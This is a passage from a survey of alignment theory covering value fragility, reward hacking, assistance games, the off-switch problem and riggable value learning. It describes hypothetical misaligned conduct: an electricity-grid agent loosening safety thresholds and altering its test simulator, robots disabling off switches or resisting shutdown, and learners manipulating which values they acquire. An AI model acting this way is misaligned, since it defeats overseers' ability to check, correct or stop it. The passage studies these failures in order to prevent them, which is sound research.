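Yudkowsky supports the first premise with thought experiments. In one, a mind has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays a single excellent experience forever. In another, a mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. In a third, a machine makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a machine is possible.

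Yudkowsky also uses boredom as his example for the second premise. Exploring is useful, but he argues that most goals call for only a limited amount of it, after which the best plan is to repeat the best option found so far. A successful mind therefore need not keep seeking novelty. People want novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to make them that way.

Some readers would be happy to leave the future to minds quite unlike ours. Yudkowsky would be too, if those minds led lives worth living, but he points out that this preference is itself a human value, which a machine that only maximizes paperclips would not have.

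The essay does not claim that every omission is fatal. It gives little attention to the fourth premise, and much of the later disagreement is about that premise.

### Complexity and fragility

MIRI often presented fragility together with complexity, the claim that no short formula generates everything people value. Neither claim implies the other.

Suppose a woman cares about a thousand unrelated things, and the worth of her life is a sum to which each contributes little. Her values are complex, because nobody could write them down briefly, but a machine that left one out would do her very little harm. Now suppose the worth of her life is instead the product of three numbers. That formula is very short, but the product is zero if any of the numbers is zero.

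A short note, *Formalizing the fragility of values*, gives an even simpler case of fragility. Putting a minus sign in front of a perfect description of human values changes the description by roughly one bit, but a machine that optimises the result will produce the worst outcome it can. The note also gives a case with no fragility, in which the loss function is shaped like a smooth bowl with the best outcome at the bottom, so a small shift in the bowl moves the bottom only slightly. The note predicts that the errors likely to occur in practice would include a fair share of both catastrophic and non-catastrophic ones.

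The complexity of human values thus supports the priorities paper's recommendation that machines learn them, but the fragility of those values is a reason to doubt that machines will learn them accurately enough.

### An example with three goods

Suppose a care home has 12 hours of staff time a day to divide between meals, cleaning and conversation with the residents. Software draws up the rota using an objective that covers meals and cleaning but omits conversation, so it gives 6 hours to meals, 6 to cleaning and none to conversation.

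Suppose a day's value to the residents is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each activity. The best rota gives 4 hours to each activity and is worth 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The software's rota is worth √6 + √6 + 0, or about 4.9, so the residents lose less than a fifth of the value. If the value is instead the product of the hours, the same rota is still best and is worth 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, but the software's rota is worth 6 × 6 × 0 = 0.

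The loss therefore depends on whether one good can make up for the lack of another. Yudkowsky's thought experiments are convincing to the extent that the missing dimension seems to multiply the value of the others, so that without it the total is zero. Consciousness is a strong candidate, since it is hard to see what a pleasure is worth if nobody feels it. Novelty is a weaker one, because a good day may still have value if it repeats forever.

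Leaving a good out is also much worse than giving it too little weight. Suppose the day's worth is the product of the hours given to each good, and the software gives conversation half its proper importance by taking the square root of its hours before multiplying. The software then gives 4.8 hours each to meals and cleaning and 2.4 to conversation, for a worth of about 55 out of 64. At a tenth of its proper importance, conversation still gets over half an hour, and the day is worth about 19.

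The damage also depends on how hard the system optimises. Suppose the staff start with 8 hours of conversation, 2 hours of meals and 2 hours of cleaning, and the software gradually changes the rota to increase its own measure, which is meal hours multiplied by cleaning hours.

| Meals | Cleaning | Conversation | Software's score | Worth as a product | Worth as a sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
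| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 54 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 25 | 50 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 4.9 |

The faulty objective makes the residents' days better until each activity gets 4 hours, and then makes them worse. A manager who looked only at the early results would think the objective was fine.

### When the loss has no limit

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when a rise like this must be followed by a fall. Zhuang was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded, so researchers associated with Russell did take up the question that the priorities paper left out.

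In their model, the state of the world has *L* attributes, and a person's utility *U* rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase forever. A robot has a proxy objective that includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and it changes the world in small steps to maximize that proxy.

If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the resources to raise one that its objective includes. This is close to Russell's 2014 remark about unconstrained variables, except that his "often" becomes "always" within the model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome may not be bad, since the lowest level might be tolerable.

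Their main theorem gives two conditions for unlimited loss. The first is that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* must be compact, meaning here that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Optimizing any incomplete proxy then eventually lowers utility to *u* or below, however low *u* is and whatever algorithm the robot uses. They also proved a converse, that if the compactness condition fails, a robot can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

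The usual cause is diminishing returns. The tenth hour of cleaning does less good than the first. As a system moves resources into the goods its objective includes, each additional hour spent on them helps people less, and each hour taken from the neglected good hurts them more.

The care home with the product formula fits the theorem if each attribute is the logarithm of the hours, so that the logarithms add up to total utility. Taking logarithms does not change how the days rank. As conversation shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and so does total utility. "Arbitrarily low" in the theorem and "worth nothing" in the product can thus describe the same day on two different scales. In the square-root version, total utility cannot fall without limit because no good can contribute less than zero.

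Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four amounts, and the squares of those amounts can add up to at most 100. The best ranking has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If the designer counts only revenue and engagement, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14.1. In their simulation, optimizing only two attributes raised utility at first but eventually lowered it below its starting level, whichever two the designer counted.

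They proved that two remedies can work. One is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the robot would then have to avoid changing many things that nobody has told it about.

Alternatively, a person could replace the objective at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because a wasteful robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assumed an efficient robot, which lowers omitted attributes only as far as it needs to. If the person always sets it to work on the *J* attributes where extra resources would currently help her most, and she steps in often enough relative to how fast it changes the world, her utility is certain to rise until at least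 *J* + 1 attributes are equally pressing. In the care home, the software would work on meals and cleaning while they were short and would stop at 4 hours each.

The person can reach the best possible state by combining the two remedies. At each step, she has the robot trade some of the attribute that matters least at the margin for more of the one that matters most, and hold everything else fixed.

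All this assumes that she knows what she currently lacks most, including things she has never put into words, and that the robot does not stop her from changing its objective. In this model, an incomplete objective is safe only while somebody can still replace it, so correction and values depend on each other, although the priorities paper treated them as separate topics.

### Proxies that never mislead

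Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied where optimisation ends up. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied a stronger requirement, that raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They called a proxy that meets it unhackable. They showed that leaving some terms out of the true reward, or ignoring fine distinctions between outcomes that are about equally good, usually fails to produce an unhackable proxy.

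Suppose an hour of a cleaning robot's time has a true value of 2 if it sweeps, 1 if it dusts and 0 if it idles. The proxy omits the difference between sweeping and dusting, assigning 1 to an hour of either and 0 to an hour of idling. A robot that sweeps 60% of the time and idles for the rest averages 0.6 an hour on the proxy and 1.2 in true value. If it switches to dusting all the time, the proxy rises to 1 but the true value falls to 1.

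The problem arises because the agent can mix activities. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing in each state, and two different sets of weights will disagree about whether some trade between activities is an improvement. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when the proxy or the true reward is constant. If the robot had to pick a single activity, the proxy would be safe, because sweeping and dusting would score equally and both would score higher than idling. Useful unhackable proxies always exist when the agent is limited to deterministic policies or to a finite list of policies.

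This definition is very strict, because a proxy fails if it ever lowers the true reward, even slightly. The cleaning robot's proxy fails, but a robot that maximised it would still spend all its time cleaning. The theorem therefore shows that designers can't expect a simplified objective to be right about every possible change, but it doesn't show that value is fragile.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a test closer to what engineers worry about. It starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, such as a system's behaviour before it was trained on the proxy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the reference policy, so the result depends on the starting point. A care home that starts with 8 hours of conversation ends up worse off under either formula. If the staff had started by talking for all 12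 hours and serving no meals, the day would have been worth about 3.5 by the square-root formula, and optimising even the faulty objective would have improved it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that optimising a proxy after repairing it with feedback cannot make the agent do worse than its reference policy.

### Goodhart's law

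All of these cases are examples of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which the severity of the problem depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extremely good options.

Suppose a teacher uses software to mark 10,000 essays out of 10. The marks are right to within a point, except that ten essays contain a phrase for which the software wrongly adds 50 points. Only 1% of the 1,000 essays with the highest marks contain the phrase, but all of the top ten do. If the phrase is equally common in good and bad essays, picking the top ten will give her essays of about average quality, no better than a random choice. If it occurs mainly in bad essays, she would do better to choose at random.

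In the general version, the proxy is the true goal plus an error, and the system considers only the options with the highest proxy scores. If very good options are more common than errors of the same size, stricter selection keeps helping. As large errors become relatively more common, strict selection becomes useless and then harmful. A reward function can therefore be accurate on average and pass tests on ordinary cases but still fail under strong optimisation.

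In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to keep it safe. Their agent knows its environment and maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. They compare it with two others. One knows nothing, like a robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and does no harm. The other is a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They define a catastrophe as a result below a threshold set between the results of these two agents. In this model the danger comes from competence, since an agent that acts at random is safe.

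To stay above the threshold, the agent's reward must carry at least *D*/*p* bits of information about what the designer really wants. Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. *D* measures how far a safe result is from what a random goal would produce, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. *D* is divided by *p* because any one good outcome the designer describes may turn out to be impossible, so the reward has to rank enough safe outcomes highly that at least one will be achievable.

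Suppose that, in the simplest version of the model, one outcome in a million is safe, *p* is also one in a million, and the agent must be safe at least half the time. *D* is then about 9 bits, and the reward must carry about 9 million bits, or roughly a megabyte. A designer could easily supply that much, but Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger in practice. For an agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is a whole history of future requests, data and logs. Describing one might take terabytes, and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of such histories.

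One example of the difficulty is an agent that manages the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but could not list every trick in advance.

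The theorem covers learned rewards as well as hand-written ones, because a set of human choices can't contain more information than its own size. The theorem's main weakness is the assumption that the true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. Real preferences are related, so someone who would hate a blackout in January would hate one in February too. Marklund and colleagues extended the theorem to clusters of similar outcomes, where the agent generalises perfectly within a cluster but not at all between clusters. They argued that the bound would probably stay large. However, a machine that inferred values from other values, as de Font-Reaulx proposed, would also generalise between clusters, and nobody has yet worked out how much this would reduce the bound.

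Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer provides, some reward, optimised to a limited degree, does better than acting without knowledge. Engineers already limit optimisation, for example by penalising a language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, or by stopping training early. In the care home example, too, the best day is in the middle of the table. But the theorem shows only that a safe amount of optimisation exists, and a designer would still have to find it. Limiting optimisation also gives up some of the good a system could do.

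### Whether learned goals fail in the same way

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, questioned the fragility argument in her 2019 post *but exactly how complex and fragile*. She observed that in the usual examples, somebody writes a description of human values and forgets a whole item, such as consciousness. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine that has learned what faces look like from many pictures will also have an imperfect idea of them, but what it produces will probably look very much like a face. She guessed that learned values would be somewhat wrong, but much closer to actual human values than a written description would be.

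A simple bound supports part of her case by showing that values are not fragile to errors that are small everywhere. Suppose a learned reward is never wrong by more than *ε* in any situation. At worst, it overrates the plan that scores highest under it by *ε* a step and underrates the best plan by *ε* a step, so the chosen plan is at most 2*ε* a step worse than the best one.

Whether an error in the reward is small depends on how much reward is achievable. In the airport example, which is based on a theorem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the machine's reward for the airport was wrong by 3 points an hour. That is small compared with the 40 for the beach, but it was enough to outweigh the man's best possible average of about 0.4.

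Keeping errors small in every situation is harder still. A trained system is usually accurate about situations like those in its training data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the data used to train its evaluator. For such outputs, the score can depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

Readers of Grace's post made the same point about her analogy with faces. A typical face from a trained system may look fine, but an optimiser searches for the image with the highest possible face score. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image classifier, with no other constraint, they tend to get noise and strange patterns. By this argument, her analogy works for a machine that produces typical examples of what people value, but not for one that searches for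 extreme ones. Another reader noted that outcomes that seem similar to us may be far apart in a machine's representation, so "slightly wrong" has no clear meaning until someone specifies how to measure distance.

Grace also challenged the assumption that a machine's first set of values would be final. If AI systems gradually become a large part of the world and people can still modify them, the outcome depends on whether people correct the errors faster than the systems gain influence. People, companies and political processes already have imperfect goals, and laws and social pressure do much to restrain them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about slow robots is a formal version of this argument. It also shows that the argument depends on people noticing the errors in time and on the systems accepting correction. Grace added that even permanently fixed values with some errors might produce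 a future we would recognise as wonderful, though not the best possible.

People's values also differ. If every difference were fatal, giving unlimited power to a close friend with slightly different values would be a disaster, yet many people would expect it to go fairly well. A defender of the fragility thesis can reply that friends mostly care about the same things but weight them differently. In the care home example, halving the weight of conversation reduced the value by only about 14%, even when worth was calculated as a product. But this reply narrows the thesis. Errors of weight are often tolerable, and the serious danger comes from omissions and from concepts that break down in unusual situations.

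Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They return to the machine that lacks only a liking for novelty and say they don't expect it to exist, because engineers skilled enough to give a machine every other human value could almost certainly keep it from acting until they had finished. They use the example only to show that a machine can share many of our desires and still produce a terrible future.

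They also distinguish a machine given only part of human value from one given all of it at a low weight. Only the second would give people a small share of a good future. The care home software would still allot some time to conversation at a tenth of its proper weight, but none at zero weight. Even a machine that gave a little weight to "free people getting what they want" might interpret the phrase badly. It might grant every wish, including a wish for everyone's destruction, or hold people for ever to the values of the 2020s, or count worms as people and build a paradise for them.

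However, Yudkowsky and Soares no longer describe the task as completing a list. They think identifying every human desire and giving each the right weight would be hopeless but also unnecessary, because a machine could in principle have a goal that refers to people and to whatever they are trying to achieve. This resembles the "do what I mean" design that Soares discussed in 2015. They doubt that present training methods could reliably produce such a goal, and they think it matters more that a machine let people correct it. Their 2025 argument thus depends less on how many values people have than on what goals training gives a machine, which theorems about omitted features can't settle.

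### What follows for inverse reinforcement learning

If a machine maximises a reward function produced by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the theorems apply to that function as they would to one written by hand. Methods that rely on a fixed list of features therefore have the same problem when the list leaves something out.

Learning a goal from behavior has one advantage over writing it by hand. Suppose a good manager gives 4 hours each to meals, cleaning and conversation, but an observer has only meals and cleaning on his list of what matters. To him, she appears to waste a third of her staff's time every day. Such regular waste suggests that his list is missing something, a warning that a programmer who writes down an objective doesn't get. The observer could still ignore the clue, because the noisy-choice model lets him conclude that the manager is careless.

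This clue is available only for goods that people visibly give something up for. Rotas include no hours for keeping the air breathable, so a machine could study them for years without learning that residents need air. That would not matter for software that only plans staff time, but it could matter a great deal for a machine that could change the air.

Behaviour may also fail to show how goods combine. A manager who always picks the best rota gives 4 hours to each activity whether worth is a sum of square roots or a product. An observer who sees only this can't tell whether forgetting conversation would lose the residents a fifth of the value or all of it. He would learn more if circumstances changed, for example if the residents' hearing got worse and each conversation took twice as long. The manager would still spend 4 hours on conversation if worth were the product, but only 2.4 hours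 if it were the sum of square roots.

IRL can therefore make some omissions less likely, but it does not reduce the damage from those that remain. In the models above, the damage is smaller when the machine optimises less hard or when people can keep correcting its goal. Inferring a reward from behaviour does not by itself ensure either condition.

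## Mathematical results on acting while unsure of the objective

A machine that treats the reward function it infers through IRL as a guess has some reason to hold back and to accept correction. Most of the later theory that grew out of IRL develops this idea and returns to two topics that the priorities paper left out: how a machine should ask people about their values, and what happens if it can influence their answers.

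### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected to the simplest use of IRL, in which a robot watches people, infers their reward function and adopts it. A robot that watched its owner get her morning coffee would learn that coffee is rewarding and want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have it. The owner would also be a poor teacher if she just made coffee as efficiently as possible, because the robot would never see where she keeps the spare supplies or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate.

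Russell was one of the co-authors. They proposed a model that researchers now call an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, and it changes the Markov decision process in four ways:

- Both players act, and the next state depends on both actions.
- The reward is *R*(*s*, *a*, *b*; *θ*), where *a* is the human's action, *b* is the robot's, and *θ* stands for the human's preferences, which never change.
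- The human knows *θ*. The robot knows only how likely each possible *θ* was at the start.
- Both players get the same reward.

The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though neither is an explicit goal. In ordinary IRL, the robot only watches, and it assumes that the human acts as if she were alone. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates the difference with two cooks. In an assistance game, the robot can start helping before it knows which recipe the human has in mind.

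Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an expert demonstration is not always the best way to teach a robot. In their example, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the human and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*.

Suppose *θ* is 0.49. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each would be worth only 1. The robot infers that she prefers staples, probably by a lot, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own output is then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more.

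Her best strategy is to make one of each when *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert would do so only at exactly 0.5. Making two staples followed by 90 more is worth 92(1 − *θ*), and the mixed plan is always worth 1 + 50 = 51. These values are equal at the lower limit.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also reports a simulation with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, in which a program playing the human moved around a grid. The expert version of the program went straight to the best spot and stayed there. The teaching version also visited other good areas, and the robot did better with it on all three measures. The robot learned most when it expected the human to be fairly rational but not perfectly so.

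*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related limit on robots that only watch experts. Suppose chopping onions is the only good first step for a soup and one of two equally good first steps for a curry. A robot that initially thinks soup and curry equally likely, then sees a perfect cook chop onions, can become only two-thirds sure she is making soup. The cook could make her plan clear by getting out the soup bowls first, but that would be a less efficient way to cook.

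The best strategies for an assistance game are hard to compute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the robot needs to remember only its current beliefs about *θ*, which makes the problem exponentially easier than general games of this type. But the calculation assumes that the human and the robot both follow an agreed plan, and engineers can't program the human to follow it.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

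*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied the same approach to rewards that engineers write by hand. In its example, Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She has dirt paths and lawns in mind and doesn't consider that the robot might meet lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally may drive into the lava, because the function doesn't penalize it.

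Inverse reward design treats the written function as evidence about what Alice wants. It applies the noisy-choice model to her choice of reward function, as with the customer's choice of tea. The probability that she writes a particular function rises with the true value of the behaviour it would produce in the environment she had in mind. That environment had no lava, so functions that punish, ignore or reward lava would all have produced the same behaviour there, and the robot can't tell which of them she meant.

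Uncertainty alone does not make the robot careful. Suppose the route around the lava takes 10 steps and the route across it takes 6, the robot loses 1 point per step, and it assigns equal probability to touching lava being worth −20, 0 or 20 points. Lava is then worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises its expected score takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst case instead. In that case it would lose 26 points on the short route and 10 on the long one, so it goes around.

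In the simplest tests, the robot reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, it had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square of ground. It still mostly avoided lava when Alice's reward was a direct function of those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

This partly achieves the ambiguity identification that MIRI wanted, since the robot finds a gap in its instructions that nobody pointed out. The method also helps with Soares's example of the machine that asks about wind before brains. If the wind varied in the situations Alice considered and her reward didn't depend on it, she probably doesn't care about wind. But if every happy person in those situations had a brain, the robot can't tell from her reward how much brains matter.

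But many unimportant things will also have stayed the same in those situations, and the method doesn't rank them. A robot that plans for the worst case avoids changes to any of them, including good surprises such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected questions to the designer to be essential, but left them to future work. Their method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that this set can be richer than the set of functions the designer chooses from. The designer can then write a simple reward while the robot considers complicated ones, although somebody still has to choose the richer set.

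### When a machine gains by asking

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot unsure of its objective would let a person switch it off. The robot can carry out its planned action at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. Being off has a value of 0.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A reliable human would allow the action only when it was good, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and is the robot's best option.

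Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, and the robot is 95% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. If the robot asks, the human allows a good action 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, so asking is worth 0.95 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.3 × 20 = 6.35. The robot therefore stops asking, because acting at once is worth more.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Human's error rate | Value of acting at once | Value of asking |
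|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 6 |
| 60% | 30% | −2 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 0% | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 30% | 8.5 | 6.35 |

Whether the robot stops asking here depends on both its confidence and the human's error rate. With a 30% error rate, it stops once it is more than about 82% sure. At 95% confidence, it keeps asking only if it thinks she errs less than about 9.5% of the time, and at 99% confidence the limit is about 2%.

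Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot never gains by disabling the switch. It strictly prefers asking her if it thinks the action could be either good or bad, because her decision gives it information about what she wants. If the robot is certain of the action's value, it asks only if she never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches similar conclusions for a robot that estimates a person's preferences from what she communicates. If she is not fully rational, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain about her preferences.

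The same calculation applies if the human errs because she lacks information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a result by Garber and colleagues on a version of the game in which each player may know things the other doesn't. This can lead even a robot with the right goals to resist shutdown. The result matters for very capable machines because they will often know things their supervisors don't.

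### Fully updated deference

A robot in an assistance game defers to the human because the human has information it lacks, and this reason weakens as the robot learns. MIRI's side based an objection on this, called "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as MIRI's reply to Russell's research centre. The fullest statement of the objection is *Problem of fully updated deference* on Arbital, a website that published many explanations of MIRI's ideas.

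Suppose a machine is unsure which of three utility functions is correct and starts to act on the first. When its programmers walk towards the off switch, it infers that the first function was wrong and gives the other two even odds. It could pursue a compromise between them, or shut down and let the programmers pursue the right one. If, for example, the compromise would score 40 and the programmers would score 60, the machine should shut down.

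But the machine may instead be able to prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that function itself. If this would score 90, the machine prefers it to shutting down. A capable machine could also foresee that it will eventually know enough to stop deferring, and resist shutdown from the start so that it can act on what it learns.

Arbital argues that keeping the machine unsure forever would not keep it deferring to people. If people's behaviour reveals which function is right, the machine can learn it by watching them, and if their behaviour reveals nothing, the machine has no reason to defer to them. Once it can't learn any more, it averages over the remaining possibilities and acts as if the average were its fixed goal.

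People need an off switch in case the machine learns the wrong values, but a machine that has learned them will have stopped accepting correction. This would be harmless if the learning led to the right values, because people wouldn't need to correct the machine.

### What happens when the machine starts with the wrong beliefs

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI supported, gives a worked example of this. The unknown *θ* is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52*θ*, so it either gains 2 or loses 50, and a safe action is always worth 1. In 10% of games, a programmer's sign error makes the machine calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52*θ*. Since this is always more than 1, the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human says.

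*θ* is 1 in half of these cases, so the human loses 50 in 5% of all games, which averages to a loss of 2.5 per game. She can gain at most 2 in each of the other games, so she loses on average whatever strategy she uses.

A shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine expects to gain by ignoring it. If engineers build the machine to obey the command, the human can order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys, which gives her an average of 0.9. But the machine will avoid the situation in which the command works if it can.

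Carey also considered rewarding the machine for shutting down. A large reward makes even a working machine switch itself off. A reward equal to what it would otherwise have received makes it indifferent, so it will avoid the switch if doing so brings even a tiny benefit. He preferred a small, separate shutdown module that engineers could check thoroughly, combined with a design that gives the machine no reason to remove the module.

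Carey noted that, with only trivial changes to the example, a wrong prior (mistaken initial beliefs) could cause the same failure. The off-switch arithmetic shows how. Suppose a robot is 95% sure that its action is good and thinks people err 30% of the time. If someone tells it to stop, it is still 89% sure and expects to gain 6.7 by going ahead. Three people would have to tell it to stop, independently of one another, before stopping became the better choice. If its designers had given the bad outcome a probability of zero, no number of people could persuade it.

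### Russell's replies

Russell and his co-authors had addressed part of this in their paper on the off switch, where they argued that a machine should sometimes refuse to defer. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also noted that a machine which knew exactly what a person wanted would still have a reason to listen to her if she knew some fact about the world that it did not.

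They thought the danger came from confidence that the evidence did not justify. They warned that an overconfident machine would be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to ask but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

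"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the paper's model. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide. Arbital describes essentially the same plan.

The two sides agree on much of the mathematics but mainly disagree about whether designers can give a machine starting beliefs from which it will learn the right values. The 2016 paper on assistance games ends by calling for machines that provably converge to the right purpose. According to Arbital, no formal proposal for this had survived criticism as of 2017. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports the pessimistic view on Arbital by showing that watching people can't correct a wrong assumption about how their behaviour reflects their values.

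The objection is weaker for a machine that can't learn much without people's cooperation. Disabling the switch would cut off most of its information, so uncertainty can keep it cautious when its designers are most likely to find mistakes. The objection is strongest for the machines that worried MIRI most, which could prevent a shutdown and learn about people in other ways.

### Shutdown that does not depend on uncertainty

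Several recent proposals try to make machines accept shutdown even when they are sure of their goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a small set of separate utility functions, ranked in strict order so that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proved that this makes the machine corrigible in a one-round version of the off-switch game, and the proof does not require the machine to be unsure of people's preferences.

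*The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses another way to avoid relying on uncertainty, the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for machines with incomplete preferences. Such a machine could prefer one way of spending an hour to another but have no preference between running for one hour and running for two. It would then have no reason to give anything up to delay or cause a shutdown.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) brings these ideas back into the assistance game by adding an on-or-off choice to everything the robot can do. The robot should shut down on command, neither block nor cause the command, and otherwise do its job well. In non-Archimedean utilities, some things outweigh any amount of others, as in Nayebi's ranking.

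Nayebi and Thornley treat accepting correction as a separate problem from learning values. If their approaches work, a mistake in a machine's values need not stop people from switching it off. But these approaches don't help the machine find out what people want.

### Learners that gain by changing what they learn

A machine that acts while still learning its goal may prefer to learn some goals rather than others. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with a machine that doesn't know whether it is good to bake cakes or to kill people. It assigns each possibility a 50% probability and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmer which is right, and it already expects the programmer to say that baking cakes is good.

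If the agent asks, it will value only cake and will bake one, for a score of 1. If it doesn't ask, it remains undecided and causes three deaths, for a score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have chosen to ask and might have manipulated the process to get the higher-scoring answer.

To fix this, Armstrong proposed a rule he called "conservation of expected ethics". A machine that knows what it will be told should already believe it. More precisely, none of its actions should change, on average, what it expects to believe later about which values are right. He showed that this must also hold given any particular fact. Otherwise the machine could avoid learning a fact such as "the right option is the difficult one", because learning it would lower the machine's expected score even though it favours neither cake nor death on average.

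He did not know how to build a machine that met this condition, so he also proposed one that is indifferent to changes in its goal. Suppose it expects to score 8 under its present goal and 3 under a new one. When the goal changes, it receives 5 points in compensation, so it has no reason to resist or encourage the change. But it would sacrifice any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain under its present goal. It also has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its values.

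*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops the theory with the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Success as a banker is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, and success as a doctor is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child asks the mother. The child would do this even if asking her took away a point whichever career is right, because the remaining 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father.

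They called a learning process like this riggable, because the learner's actions can change which reward function it expects to end up with. They proved that every riggable process either already allows a case like the mother's penalty or would allow one after a single relabelling of its rewards. In such a case, the learner accepts a result that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn.

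In a simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the program avoided asking them and went directly to the banker's money. It assigned this a value of 4.9 because it still gave the two careers equal odds. The result was worth −0.1 under the reward function it would have learned from either parent, and it could have achieved 0.9.

An unriggable process can also go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black at chess, and it gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the point if the other side wins instead. Either way, there is an even chance that the point will depend on white winning or on black winning, so the process is unriggable. But the machine will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

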